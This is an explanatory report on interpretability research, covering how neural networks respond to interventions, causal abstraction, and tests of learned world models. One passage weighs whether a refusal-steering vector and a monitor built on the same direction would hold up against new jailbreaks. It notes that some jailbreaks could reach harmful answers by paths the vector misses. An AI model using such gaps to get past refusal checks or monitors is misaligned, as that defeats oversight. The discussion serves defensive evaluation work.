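# Explaining Regularities in How Learned Models Respond to Interventions

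## What a regularity under intervention is, and what may lie behind it

An interventional regularity is a pattern in how a system responds to deliberate changes. To look for one, a researcher sets one part of the system to a chosen value, lets everything else run as usual and records the result. The system shows a regularity if a whole family of such changes has the same kind of effect every time. This report covers regularities in neural networks, the learned programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Researchers look for them as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what these programs compute.

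When a network responds to interventions in a regular way, one component inside it may be responsible. Several unrelated components can also produce the same pattern together, as can the experimenter's own manipulation, and sometimes the pattern only repeats a fact about the training data. These explanations all fit the cases already tested but can predict different results in new ones.

### Inside a trained network

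A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat the input as a list of numbers *a*₀. The first layer computes a new list, *a*₁ = *f*₁(*a*₀), the next computes *a*₂ = *f*₂(*a*₁), and so on up to the last list, which is the output. The lists in between are the network's activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The functions *f* contain other numbers, called weights, which are set by training and stay fixed while the network runs. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors.

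Nobody writes the steps a network takes between input and output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training task reveals little about how a network performs it. Correct answers could come from stored examples, crude rules of thumb or a general procedure. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox here: a network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with the code can trace every cause and effect in it, but the trace is not enough to answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the network copes with a certain kind of input. Those questions need a description in larger units, such as "The network works out whether there is a carry and adds it to the tens" for a network that does addition.

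### Correlation, intervention, counterfactual

Observation alone will not establish a description like that. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates this with invented data on two genes, A and B, whose activity correlates equally strongly with a bodily trait. Knocking out gene A weakens the trait, because A is a direct cause. Knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged, because B and the trait are correlated only through a common cause. Passively measuring either gene against the trait cannot distinguish the two cases, however much data is collected, but the knock-outs can. The paper therefore defines X as having a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to some other value.

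The same gap exists in networks. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. An earlier layer might encode something else that drives both these activations and the refusal, in which case the later layer would be in the same position as gene B.

A causal model represents what one believes about such a system as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and leaves all other rules unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that one can then use the model to derive what interventions will do and which counterfactual claims are true. The simplest counterfactuals are sentences such as "if event c had not occurred, event e would not have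 occurred". The philosopher David Lewis built his 1973 theory of causation on this form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

Let X be a cause of Y, let U stand for everything else that affects Y, and let Y := 3X + U, with X and U varying independently around zero. The sign := means that changing X changes Y, but forcing Y to some value leaves X unchanged. Suppose someone observes X = 2 and Y = 6.5 and asks what Y would have been had X been 1. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compute this counterfactual in three steps. They first use the observation to find U, since 6.5 = 3 × 2 + U gives U = 0.5. They then set X to 1, and finally apply the rule again with the same U, which gives Y = 3.5. Without the observation, an intervention that sets X to 1 supports only the weaker prediction that Y will vary around 3. The counterfactual answer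 is more specific because it concerns the observed case, for which U can be calculated.

A network can process the same prompt again with one activation changed, so we can observe the counterfactual for a specified change to its activations, whereas a patient cannot go back and take the other treatment. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for raw activations, but it is a fair warning about concepts. Testing the claim "had there been no carry, the answer would have been 81" requires knowing which activations represent the carry.

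### Three places to intervene

The input is the easiest place to intervene because doing so requires no access to the network's internals. Supplying a different prompt counts as an intervention on the input variable, as the Stanford AI Lab notes, and so does deleting or shuffling parts of the prompt. But changing one feature of an input can force changes to others. In 27 + 64, the ones digits 7 and 4 add to 11, which produces a carry. Editing the prompt can't remove that carry without also changing the ones digits.

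An intervention on activations can at least target that state. The experimenter pauses the computation at some layer, overwrites part of the list of numbers and lets the later layers continue. The new values may be zeros, a disturbed version of the old values, or values copied from a run on another input. Activation steering, which *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses to improve models' answers in particular languages, changes the hidden state *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. The weights don't change, so the network is the same as before once the experimenter stops adding the vector. In a well-known case described by Beckmann and Queloz, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature, roughly a direction in the space of activations, that responds to the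 Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge.

Changes to the weights are different because they affect every later run. An engineer can overwrite weights directly, train the network further, or alter the statistics of the data before training begins. This lasting effect makes the results harder to interpret. The Stanford researchers, for instance, describe a training method that pushes a network towards the structure of a causal model chosen in advance. If the network then responds to interventions just as that model predicts, the training is the likely reason, and the result is little evidence of how the network worked before.

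### The carry in two-digit addition

Addition is a convenient example because everyone knows the rule. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 9, so the answer is 91. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum in tests on a Llama language model. Its causal model, taken from an existing benchmark, has three intermediate quantities: the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and a carry that is present whenever the ones digits add up to more than 9. If the carry is set to "absent" and the other two quantities are left alone, the answer becomes 81. The replacement value can come from any sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11.

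The same change lowers the answer to 38 + 25 from 63 to 53, and the answer to 59 + 33 from 92 to 82. Inserting a carry into 18 + 11 raises the answer from 29 to 39. The regularity is that the tens digit changes by one whatever digits are being added.

A regularity under intervention is a more specific claim than "the network can add". A test in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) illustrates the difference with three-digit numbers. The base sum is 347 + 231 = 578. The test replaces the activations in the part of the network that appears to handle the ones digit with activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where the ones digits produce a carry. If that part holds only the ones digit, the answer should be 572. If it also holds the carry, the answer should be 582. Someone who knows only that the network adds correctly cannot predict which answer it will give.

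### Four accounts of one pattern

Suppose a researcher has found a way to change a model's activations that lowers the tens digit by one in every sum tried so far. What is happening inside the model?

Perhaps the network has a single internal variable for the carry. One place in the network computes it from the ones digits, and whatever produces the tens digit reads it from there. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability, and this theory defines exactly what it means for a network to implement such a variable. Training can plausibly produce such compact structures. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network seems for a long time to only memorise its examples and then abruptly starts to get new ones right, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall. On this account,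 the intervention should work in both directions for pairs of digits that nobody has tried. The account also predicts, more specifically, that holding the variable permanently at "absent" would make every sum with a carry come out ten too low and leave every sum without one correct.

A patchwork would look the same as long as the tests included only cases it covers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each favour, say, answers in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. Such a network need not contain a carry. Several rules together shift the tens digit, different rules apply to different sums, and an intervention broad enough to affect them all produces a uniform effect.

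Standard methods can miss this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are small subsets of a network's components that preserve its behaviour on a task when the experimenter disables the rest. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the network with everything disabled. In one Llama model, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. They then mixed the two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, but nearly all its connections came from the two separate circuits, so it scored well despite containing two mechanisms.

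They also compared variants of the same task, such as the same question in active and passive wording. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. None of those 7 involved arithmetic, but the study had only five arithmetic pairs, all in one model, so these results leave the question open for addition. A patchwork should fail unevenly. The pattern should break for some group of sums that a person would not have singled out, perhaps those whose ones digits add up to exactly 10, and disabling one piece should disrupt some carries but not others.

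Or the intervention may have created the effect. A network's activations might contain one direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and a second along which a push changes the answer by ten, even if the network never uses the first to control the second. An intervention that makes the second depend on the first will then behave like a carry. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Unlike a patchwork, it may work well on new digits, because any new sum with a carry falls on the same side of the separating direction and so receives the same push. But it should fail a test that disables both directions, because the network should still add as before.

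*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of how skills interfere with one another in language models, points out that a successful intervention shows what that intervention can do, but the network may not normally produce the behavior that way. The same applies to the Golden Gate Bridge steering result, which Beckmann and Queloz take to show that the model uses the feature to generate its output. Steering set the feature to ten times its maximum, which does not happen in normal operation, so the result on its own is weaker evidence for normal use than it looks.

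The last possibility is that no deeper principle inside the model explains the regularity. A language model asked for the capital of France in fifty different wordings will probably answer "Paris" every time. The weights produce that answer, but the reason it is Paris and not Lyon lies in French history. A fact that a model has absorbed in this way is an empirical regularity. The carry could be one too, if the weights reproduce how the decimal sums in the training text behave without containing a principle from which that behaviour follows. Carrying should then be reliable where examples were plentiful and unreliable where they were rare, and a network trained on sums in base eight should start carrying at eight. This account is compatible with a shared variable, because it concerns how deep an explanation can go and leaves open how many parts of the network produce the carry.

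### What depends on the answer

In the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, a generalisation is invariant if it continues to hold under interventions. Woodward stresses that invariance comes in degrees, so a generalisation can hold within one domain and have exceptions outside it. Anyone who relies on a regularity risks being wrong about where its domain ends, and the four accounts place that boundary differently.

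Suppose a developer finds a steering vector that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, and checks it on a few hundred prompts. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, the developer can say that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it is the refusal mechanism or that it will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). If all refusals depend on one internal variable, there is good reason to expect the vector to work against new jailbreaks. If refusal is a patchwork, some jailbreak may reach a harmful answer by a path the vector doesn't affect. If the effect is an artefact, the vector may still force refusals, but a monitor that uses the same direction to predict when the unsteered chatbot will refuse could be worthless. If the pattern was absorbed from data, it may not survive the next round of training on different data.

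One response is to test whatever one intends to use without worrying about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues discuss this approach as pragmatic interpretability, and it is hard to object to for a tool that will only be used under conditions like those of its tests. But the tests may not be a good guide if the conditions or the use change, as with jailbreaks, which are designed to differ from the inputs the developer tested. Joshi and colleagues cite probes (small classifiers that read a concept off the activations) that were highly accurate but whose directions did not reliably steer behaviour, and circuits that proved brittle on inputs unlike the original ones.

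## Testing a model from outside, by changing its inputs

Anyone who can send inputs to a model and read its answers can test how far a regularity extends. Such a test also rules out one of the four accounts, because someone who only edits prompts cannot have connected two unrelated directions inside the network. But changing inputs can only distinguish between accounts that predict different answers.

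The researcher first has to state the regularity precisely enough that a test could contradict it, as with the carry rule in addition. Most further sums can't distinguish the accounts, because all of them predict a correct answer. Inputs on which the network is less reliable, such as sums written out in words, make better tests. If one carry variable serves every sum, carrying should survive the new format or break down more or less everywhere. If carrying is a patchwork, it should again fail unevenly, and if it is a regularity absorbed from the training data, it should fail where examples were rare.

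Researchers should also hold out whole kinds of change until the end. After testing a model on random sums, they learn little from a second random batch. It is better to hold out sums in which one carry causes another, such as 65 + 37. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) recommends similar tests for world models, which are learned models of how an environment changes. These tests include substituting actions held out from training and intervening on single objects. Kim objects that researchers often treat good prediction of passively recorded events as evidence about interventions.

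The last step is to check whether the responses fit a single structure. Inputs that put the structure in the same state should lead to the same behaviour afterwards, and inputs that put it in different states should lead to different behaviour on at least one follow-up input. Average accuracy does not directly measure whether the model meets either condition.

### Two causal models that fit the same data

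Suppose two lamps, A and B, are each on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. A might switch at random while B copies it with 90% reliability, or B might switch at random while A copies it just as reliably. In both cases the lamps are both on 45% of the time, both off 45%, and in each of the two mixed states 5%. The two causal models are observationally equivalent, so, as with the two genes, we need an intervention to tell them apart.

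When we switch A on by hand, B will be on with probability 0.9 if A drives B. If B drives A instead, switching A doesn't affect B, which will be on with probability 0.5.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on what observations can establish about interventions. Suppose two candidate models fit all the data but give different answers on 40% of interventions. Any set of answers must differ from at least one candidate on 20% or more of interventions, because it can match only one of them wherever they disagree. Either candidate could be the true model, so answers based on the observations alone could be wrong on at least 20% of interventions. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't lower that figure.

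They also built an image task with this flaw. Each image contains three handwritten digits, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. If the first digit is small, it selects the left of the other two digits; if it is large, it selects the right. The correct label is whether the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could use colour and ignore shape. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's 26% of the time, as often as a pure colour rule's would. With enough training images, giving one digit in ten a random colour during training reduced this to 3%.

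### Taxi routes without a map

Networks that predict sequences can be tested more thoroughly if the researcher knows the true states behind the sequences. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third on 91 million random walks.

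All the networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. On trips outside its training data, the shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still proposes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Checking only the next move can also miss differences between boards that affect which moves are legal many turns later.

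They therefore looked at longer continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two different situations and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. The true map scores 1 on every measure.

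| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These scores depend on a cut-off, because the researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another would count as a disagreement, which seems harsh. Their detour test has no such cut-off. The network chose the turns, but the researchers sometimes replaced its choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a valid route to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's trips were valid. This fell to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 6% with a 10% chance. The random-walk network held up much better, with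 74% of its trips valid even when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the random-walk network had the right map and only made occasional errors. They reconstructed a street map from the network's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the network's own error rate, and reconstructed a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the flaws in the first.

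The shortest-route network looks like a case of absorbed regularity. Its training data contained no trips that recovered from a wrong turn, and it failed as soon as it had to recover from one. The random-walk network is harder to classify, since it distinguished different places almost perfectly but often failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

### Orbits without Newton

A network may also have learned the right quantities even if its original task never reveals this. Kepler's laws could predict where planets would be, but Newton's could also answer other questions, such as how strong the force on a planet is. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained on orbits has learned Newton's laws, by training it on a little data from a new task and seeing how it generalises. This changes the weights, but the researcher still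 judges the network only by its answers.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything about an orbit, and together they make up its state. The researchers created 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of that state as the target, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised what it learned around the Newtonian state, the copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

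The researchers also trained the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r*. They then ran a program that searches for a formula matching the predictions. On five samples, the program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). As a control, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple predictor that received the true state, and it recovered Newton's law every time.

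One objection to this control is that its predictor was given each planet's mass, which the network couldn't have worked out from the positions. The sun in these simulations was at least 500 times heavier than any planet, so a planet's mass hardly affected its path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known force values from every test system in the training data, which fixes the unknown constant. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more comparable mass. The search still returned an incorrect law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, so the objection doesn't explain the network's failure.

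I put less weight on the five different formulas. The researchers take them as a sign that the network behaves as if it builds a new law for each sample.

Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the network was the same throughout. A single irregular function could also make a formula search return a different formula each time. The result shows that the force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but we can't infer from it how many mechanisms produced them.

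The same study includes the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Over 99% of the transformer's predicted moves were legal. After training on small new tasks, it was better at telling boards apart if their legal moves differed (a score of 0.63) than if their legal moves were the same (0.46). So it may well have had a shared structure coarser than the full board, and failing a test for one particular structure doesn't show that a network is a patchwork.

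A network can score poorly on this probe and still have learned something about the board from its original training. The Othello transformer scored no better than a copy trained from random weights at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But when both learned to judge which player had more tiles, the Othello transformer reached 96% accuracy and the copy reached 75%.

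Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. They gave each model an orbit with 450 observations and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor, but the test was small, with five solar systems and one style of prompt.

### What success under many changes would prove

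Two theorems address whether a system that coped with every change would have to contain a model of its environment. The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that learns how its environment has changed and then makes a decision to maximise a known utility. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as in diagnosis or prediction, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. It also requires the agent to do well under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

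They prove that for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's optimal decisions determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence utility. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as tasks where a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by up to δ, one can still recover an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. This model may omit weak causal links.

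The two lamps show how the proof works. An agent sees neither lamp and bets on whether B is on. With probability *p* someone switches A on, and otherwise they switch B off. The agent knows *p* but not which of the two happened. If A drives B, B is on with probability 0.9*p*, so a good bettor changes to "on" once *p* passes about 0.56 (1/1.8). If B drives A, the probability is 0.5*p*, and "on" is never the better bet. An observer can therefore tell from the bets which way the causation runs, and can calculate the 0.9 from the value of *p* at which the bet changes. The full proof finds these values for many mixtures and computes the causal model from them.

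Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look at new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities *P* for what follows each action. The agent can pursue goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From its choices alone, one can then estimate every *P* with an error of at most

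√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. For example, if a door opens with unknown probability, the agent must choose between "it will open at most *k* times in 100 tries" and "it will open more than *k* times". The value of *k* at which the agent switches from one goal to the other is close to 100 times the probability, and more tries give a finer estimate. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.07.

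Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about an agent's world model can be learned from its behavior on goals that concern only the immediate next step. They tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states. The agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error still shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The restriction to fully visible environments may also be unnecessary, judging by the title of *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

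Neither theorem shows how the structure is stored. Both proofs use only the agent's choices, so they would apply equally to a huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal. One could extract the same probabilities from the table, although no entry contains them. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, and claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A patchwork that passed every test would also satisfy the theorems. In practice a network is much too small to hold such a table, which makes some shared structure plausible, but the theorems don't establish this.

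The orbit results are compatible with the work of Richens and colleagues, who count any sufficiently accurate predictor of what follows each action as a world model. The orbit study instead tested whether a network generalises in terms of masses, positions and velocities, and a network can fail that test even if it predicts positions very accurately.

### How many interventions are enough

Nobody can test every change that the theorems require, so Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a way to stop early. Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection, starts with all the candidate causal models that fit the observations. It finds an intervention on which some of them disagree, performs it on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model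 was among the original candidates, all those that remain agree with it on every permitted intervention up to that cost, including those nobody has performed. The guarantee does not cover interventions above that cost.

The researchers tried this on 18 networks for the coloured-digit task, using ten images for each network. They measured the size of a recolouring as the distance the digit moved on a scale from green (0) to red (1), and the certificates covered changes of size up to 0.5. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and their sizes added up to 4.0. With random probing and the same stopping rule, the total was 33.9. For 96% of the images, the true model was among the candidates, and every certificate for those images held when the researchers checked it against all permitted interventions.

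These networks were unusually easy to study because each digit had its own subnetwork ending in a single unit. The researchers knew where to look and only had to work out what that unit responded to. In an ordinary network, they would first have to find the relevant parts. Someone also has to supply the list of candidates, and the procedure may not reveal when the right one is missing.

Three of the networks were built to expose this problem. They chose between the left and right digits by a route that bypassed the pointer's unit, but in every candidate model the unit controlled the choice. Certificates based on image edits were still correct, because the candidates could reproduce the networks' behaviour. When the procedure could also set the pointer's unit directly, 97% of runs at a cost limit of 1 ended with a false certificate. The unit had the same role in every candidate, so the procedure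 never tested that role.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend following up with random interventions, including ones on which the surviving candidates agree. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. By their formula, if the surviving candidates are wrong on 5% of interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of detecting the error.

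## Stating the supposed structure as a causal model

A claim such as "the network uses a carry" is hard to refute. If overwriting one group of neurons doesn't change the answer as expected, a defender can say that the carry is in another group, or that the network uses it differently. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to specify which activations hold the carry, what the network computes them from, and what the later layers do with them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats a network as having a causal structure when it satisfies a set of counterfactual statements about interventions. Each statement specifies an input, a change and the output that should follow, so a single run of the network can refute it.

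### Intervening and translating in either order

Much of the work on this subject uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), which is True if both pairs match or neither does. So the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

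Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that works this way. Its input is two pairs of objects. Each object is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, represented by two numbers, so the network has eight inputs. In the first layer after the input, four neurons compare the two objects in the left pair and another four compare those in the right pair.

The claim that this network implements the algorithm requires a map, usually written τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm. τ determines the value of "left pair equal" from the four left neurons, which are all zero when the objects match. When the objects differ, these neurons have one of six activation patterns, depending on which two objects appear and in which order, and τ maps all six to "not equal". τ does not use the next layer, and it determines the answer from which of the two output neurons is more active.

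Treating six patterns as one value is only safe if the later layers respond to all six in the same way. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives a medical counterexample. Researchers once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease by putting patients on different diets, and got contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease according to the consensus that the paper cites. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite results, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Total cholesterol therefore can't be a variable in a correct causal model of the disease.

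The next step is to match interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. If an experimenter overwrites all four left neurons with the pattern for an unequal pair, the matching intervention sets "left pair equal" to False. Many changes to the network have no match. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election in which 99 voters form three groups and the simple model contains only the groups' totals. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes doesn't fix any total, because the other 32 voters in the group can still vote either way. Similarly, overwriting only one of the four left neurons doesn't fix the value of "left pair equal", so the algorithm makes no prediction about the effect.

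Causal abstraction then requires that it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and translates afterwards, or translates first and intervenes afterwards. If *L* is the network, *H* the simple model, *i* an intervention on the network and ω(*i*) the matching intervention on the simple model, the condition is

τ(Solve(*L* with *i*)) = Solve(*H* with ω(*i*)),

where Solve gives the values that all the variables end up with. The equation has to hold for every *i* that has a match.

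For the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the correct output is False. The experimenter runs the network on this input but overwrites the four right neurons with their values from an input whose right pair is two triangles. The network now outputs True. The matching change in the algorithm sets "right pair equal" to True, and since the left pair is also equal, the algorithm outputs True as well. With three objects in four positions, there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks the equation for every combination.

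### Why the list of interventions matters

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this two-route condition under the name exact transformation. They were thinking of systems such as gases, where one can describe the motion of every molecule or just the temperature and pressure. Their definition allows some freedom in how interventions are matched, but every intervention on the simple model must have a match, and if one intervention on the detailed model extends another, the same must be true of their matches.

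Beckers and Halpern objected that this allows pairs of models that have little to do with each other. One of their examples has two binary variables, which we can picture as lamps A and B. In one model lamp B copies lamp A, and in the other the lamps are independent. Suppose the first model allows interventions only on lamp A, and the second allows only interventions that set both lamps to the same value. The lamps then always agree in both models, and each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, although lamp A affects lamp B only in the first.

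They fixed this by using τ to determine which interventions match. An intervention on the detailed model matches one on the simple model only if τ maps the states compatible with the first to exactly the states compatible with the second. Since τ leaves the lamps as they are, switching A alone in one model can only match switching A alone in the other, so the two models no longer pass. Beckers and Halpern also required that τ reach every state of the simple model. Otherwise the simple model could contain a switch that nothing in the detailed model ever flips, and could behave arbitrarily when that switch is flipped. They called the result a τ-abstraction, and a strong τ-abstraction if every possible intervention on the simple model has a match.

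How strict any such claim is still depends on which interventions it covers. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that the connection between the two levels weakens as the allowed interventions become sparser, and gives an example in which an exact transformation still holds even though the simple model has lost one of its causal links. A claim that an algorithm abstracts a network is therefore incomplete without a list of the interventions it covers.

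Geiger and others applied the idea to trained networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The networks classified the logical relation between two sentences, and the simple model was a small system of logic for the same task. For each variable in the simple model, the researchers picked a location in the network, copied the activations there from one example to another, and checked whether the network and the simple model gave the same answer. They concentrated on pairs of examples for which the intervention changed the output. This precaution is sensible because a location with no effect on the output would pass every test in which the output should not change.

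### Where the network may keep a variable

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most useful special case in practice. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the simple model has its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. The handmade network meets this condition, but some sensible abstractions do not. For example, if a simple model describes an object by its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and its potential energy near the ground, 9.81*mh*, the groups for both energies include the mass *m*.

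Trained networks often break the condition too, because a single neuron can help represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes "X₁ and X₂", where each X is 0 or 1. It stores the pair in two neurons, but in coordinates rotated by 20°, so neither neuron alone represents X₁. When both inputs are 1, the neurons' activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. When X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1, they are about 0.34 and 0.94. If an experimenter replaces the 1.28 in the first case with the 0.34 from the second and leaves the other neuron at 0.60, the network ends up in a state equivalent to X₁ = 0.12 and X₂ = 0.68, which no input produces.

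The remedy is to rotate the activations back by 20°, change the coordinate that now holds X₁, and undo the rotation. This gives a distributed abstraction, in which each variable has its own coordinates after an invertible transformation of the activations, called the alignment map. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses cases of this general kind to argue against Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical conditions.

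An intervention is usually defined as replacing a variable's rule with a constant or some other fixed rule. Setting X₁ while leaving X₂ as the network computes it doesn't fit this definition, because each neuron's new value has to depend on what the old rules would have produced. The 2025 version of Geiger and colleagues' theory therefore allows interventions that transform a mechanism, taking the old rule as input and returning a new one. For example, "make the tens digit 9 and keep the other digits" turns 4,725 into 4,795 and 318 into 398, which no constant could do.

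If every transformation were allowed, any model could be turned into any other with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow only transformations that behave like setting a value. Changes to two different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Fixing a digit meets both conditions, but flipping it between 0 and 1 fails the second, because flipping twice restores the original. Adding a steering vector may have useful effects, but it also fails the second condition, because adding it twice pushes the activations twice as far.

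The remaining question is which values an experimenter may insert. In principle, a strong abstraction must cover any values that have a translation, but nobody knows how to translate a pattern of activations that never occurs. Researchers therefore run the network and the algorithm on the same input and take the activations at the chosen location to mean whatever value the algorithm's variable has. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values, the claim has already failed. This method assigns no meaning to patterns that no input produces.

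*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting notion input-restricted, because the inserted values must come from runs on actual inputs. Those runs may themselves include interventions of the same kind.

| Type of abstraction | What holds each variable | Interventions that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Its own neurons | All interventions on the simple model |
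| Distributed | Its own coordinates, after an alignment map | All interventions on the simple model |
| Input-restricted distributed | Its own coordinates, after an alignment map | Those that insert values from actual runs |

According to Sutter and colleagues, practitioners typically use the version in the last row. Experiments usually can't check even this version fully. The handmade network has few enough inputs to try them all, but a language model can be tested only on a sample, and the usual score compares the final outputs without checking the variables in between. A positive result doesn't cover extreme interventions such as the Golden Gate Bridge steering, which inserted values that no ordinary input produces. The result also depends on how flexible the alignment map is allowed to be, since almost any algorithm would pass if the map had no limits.

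### Inputs that separate rival algorithms

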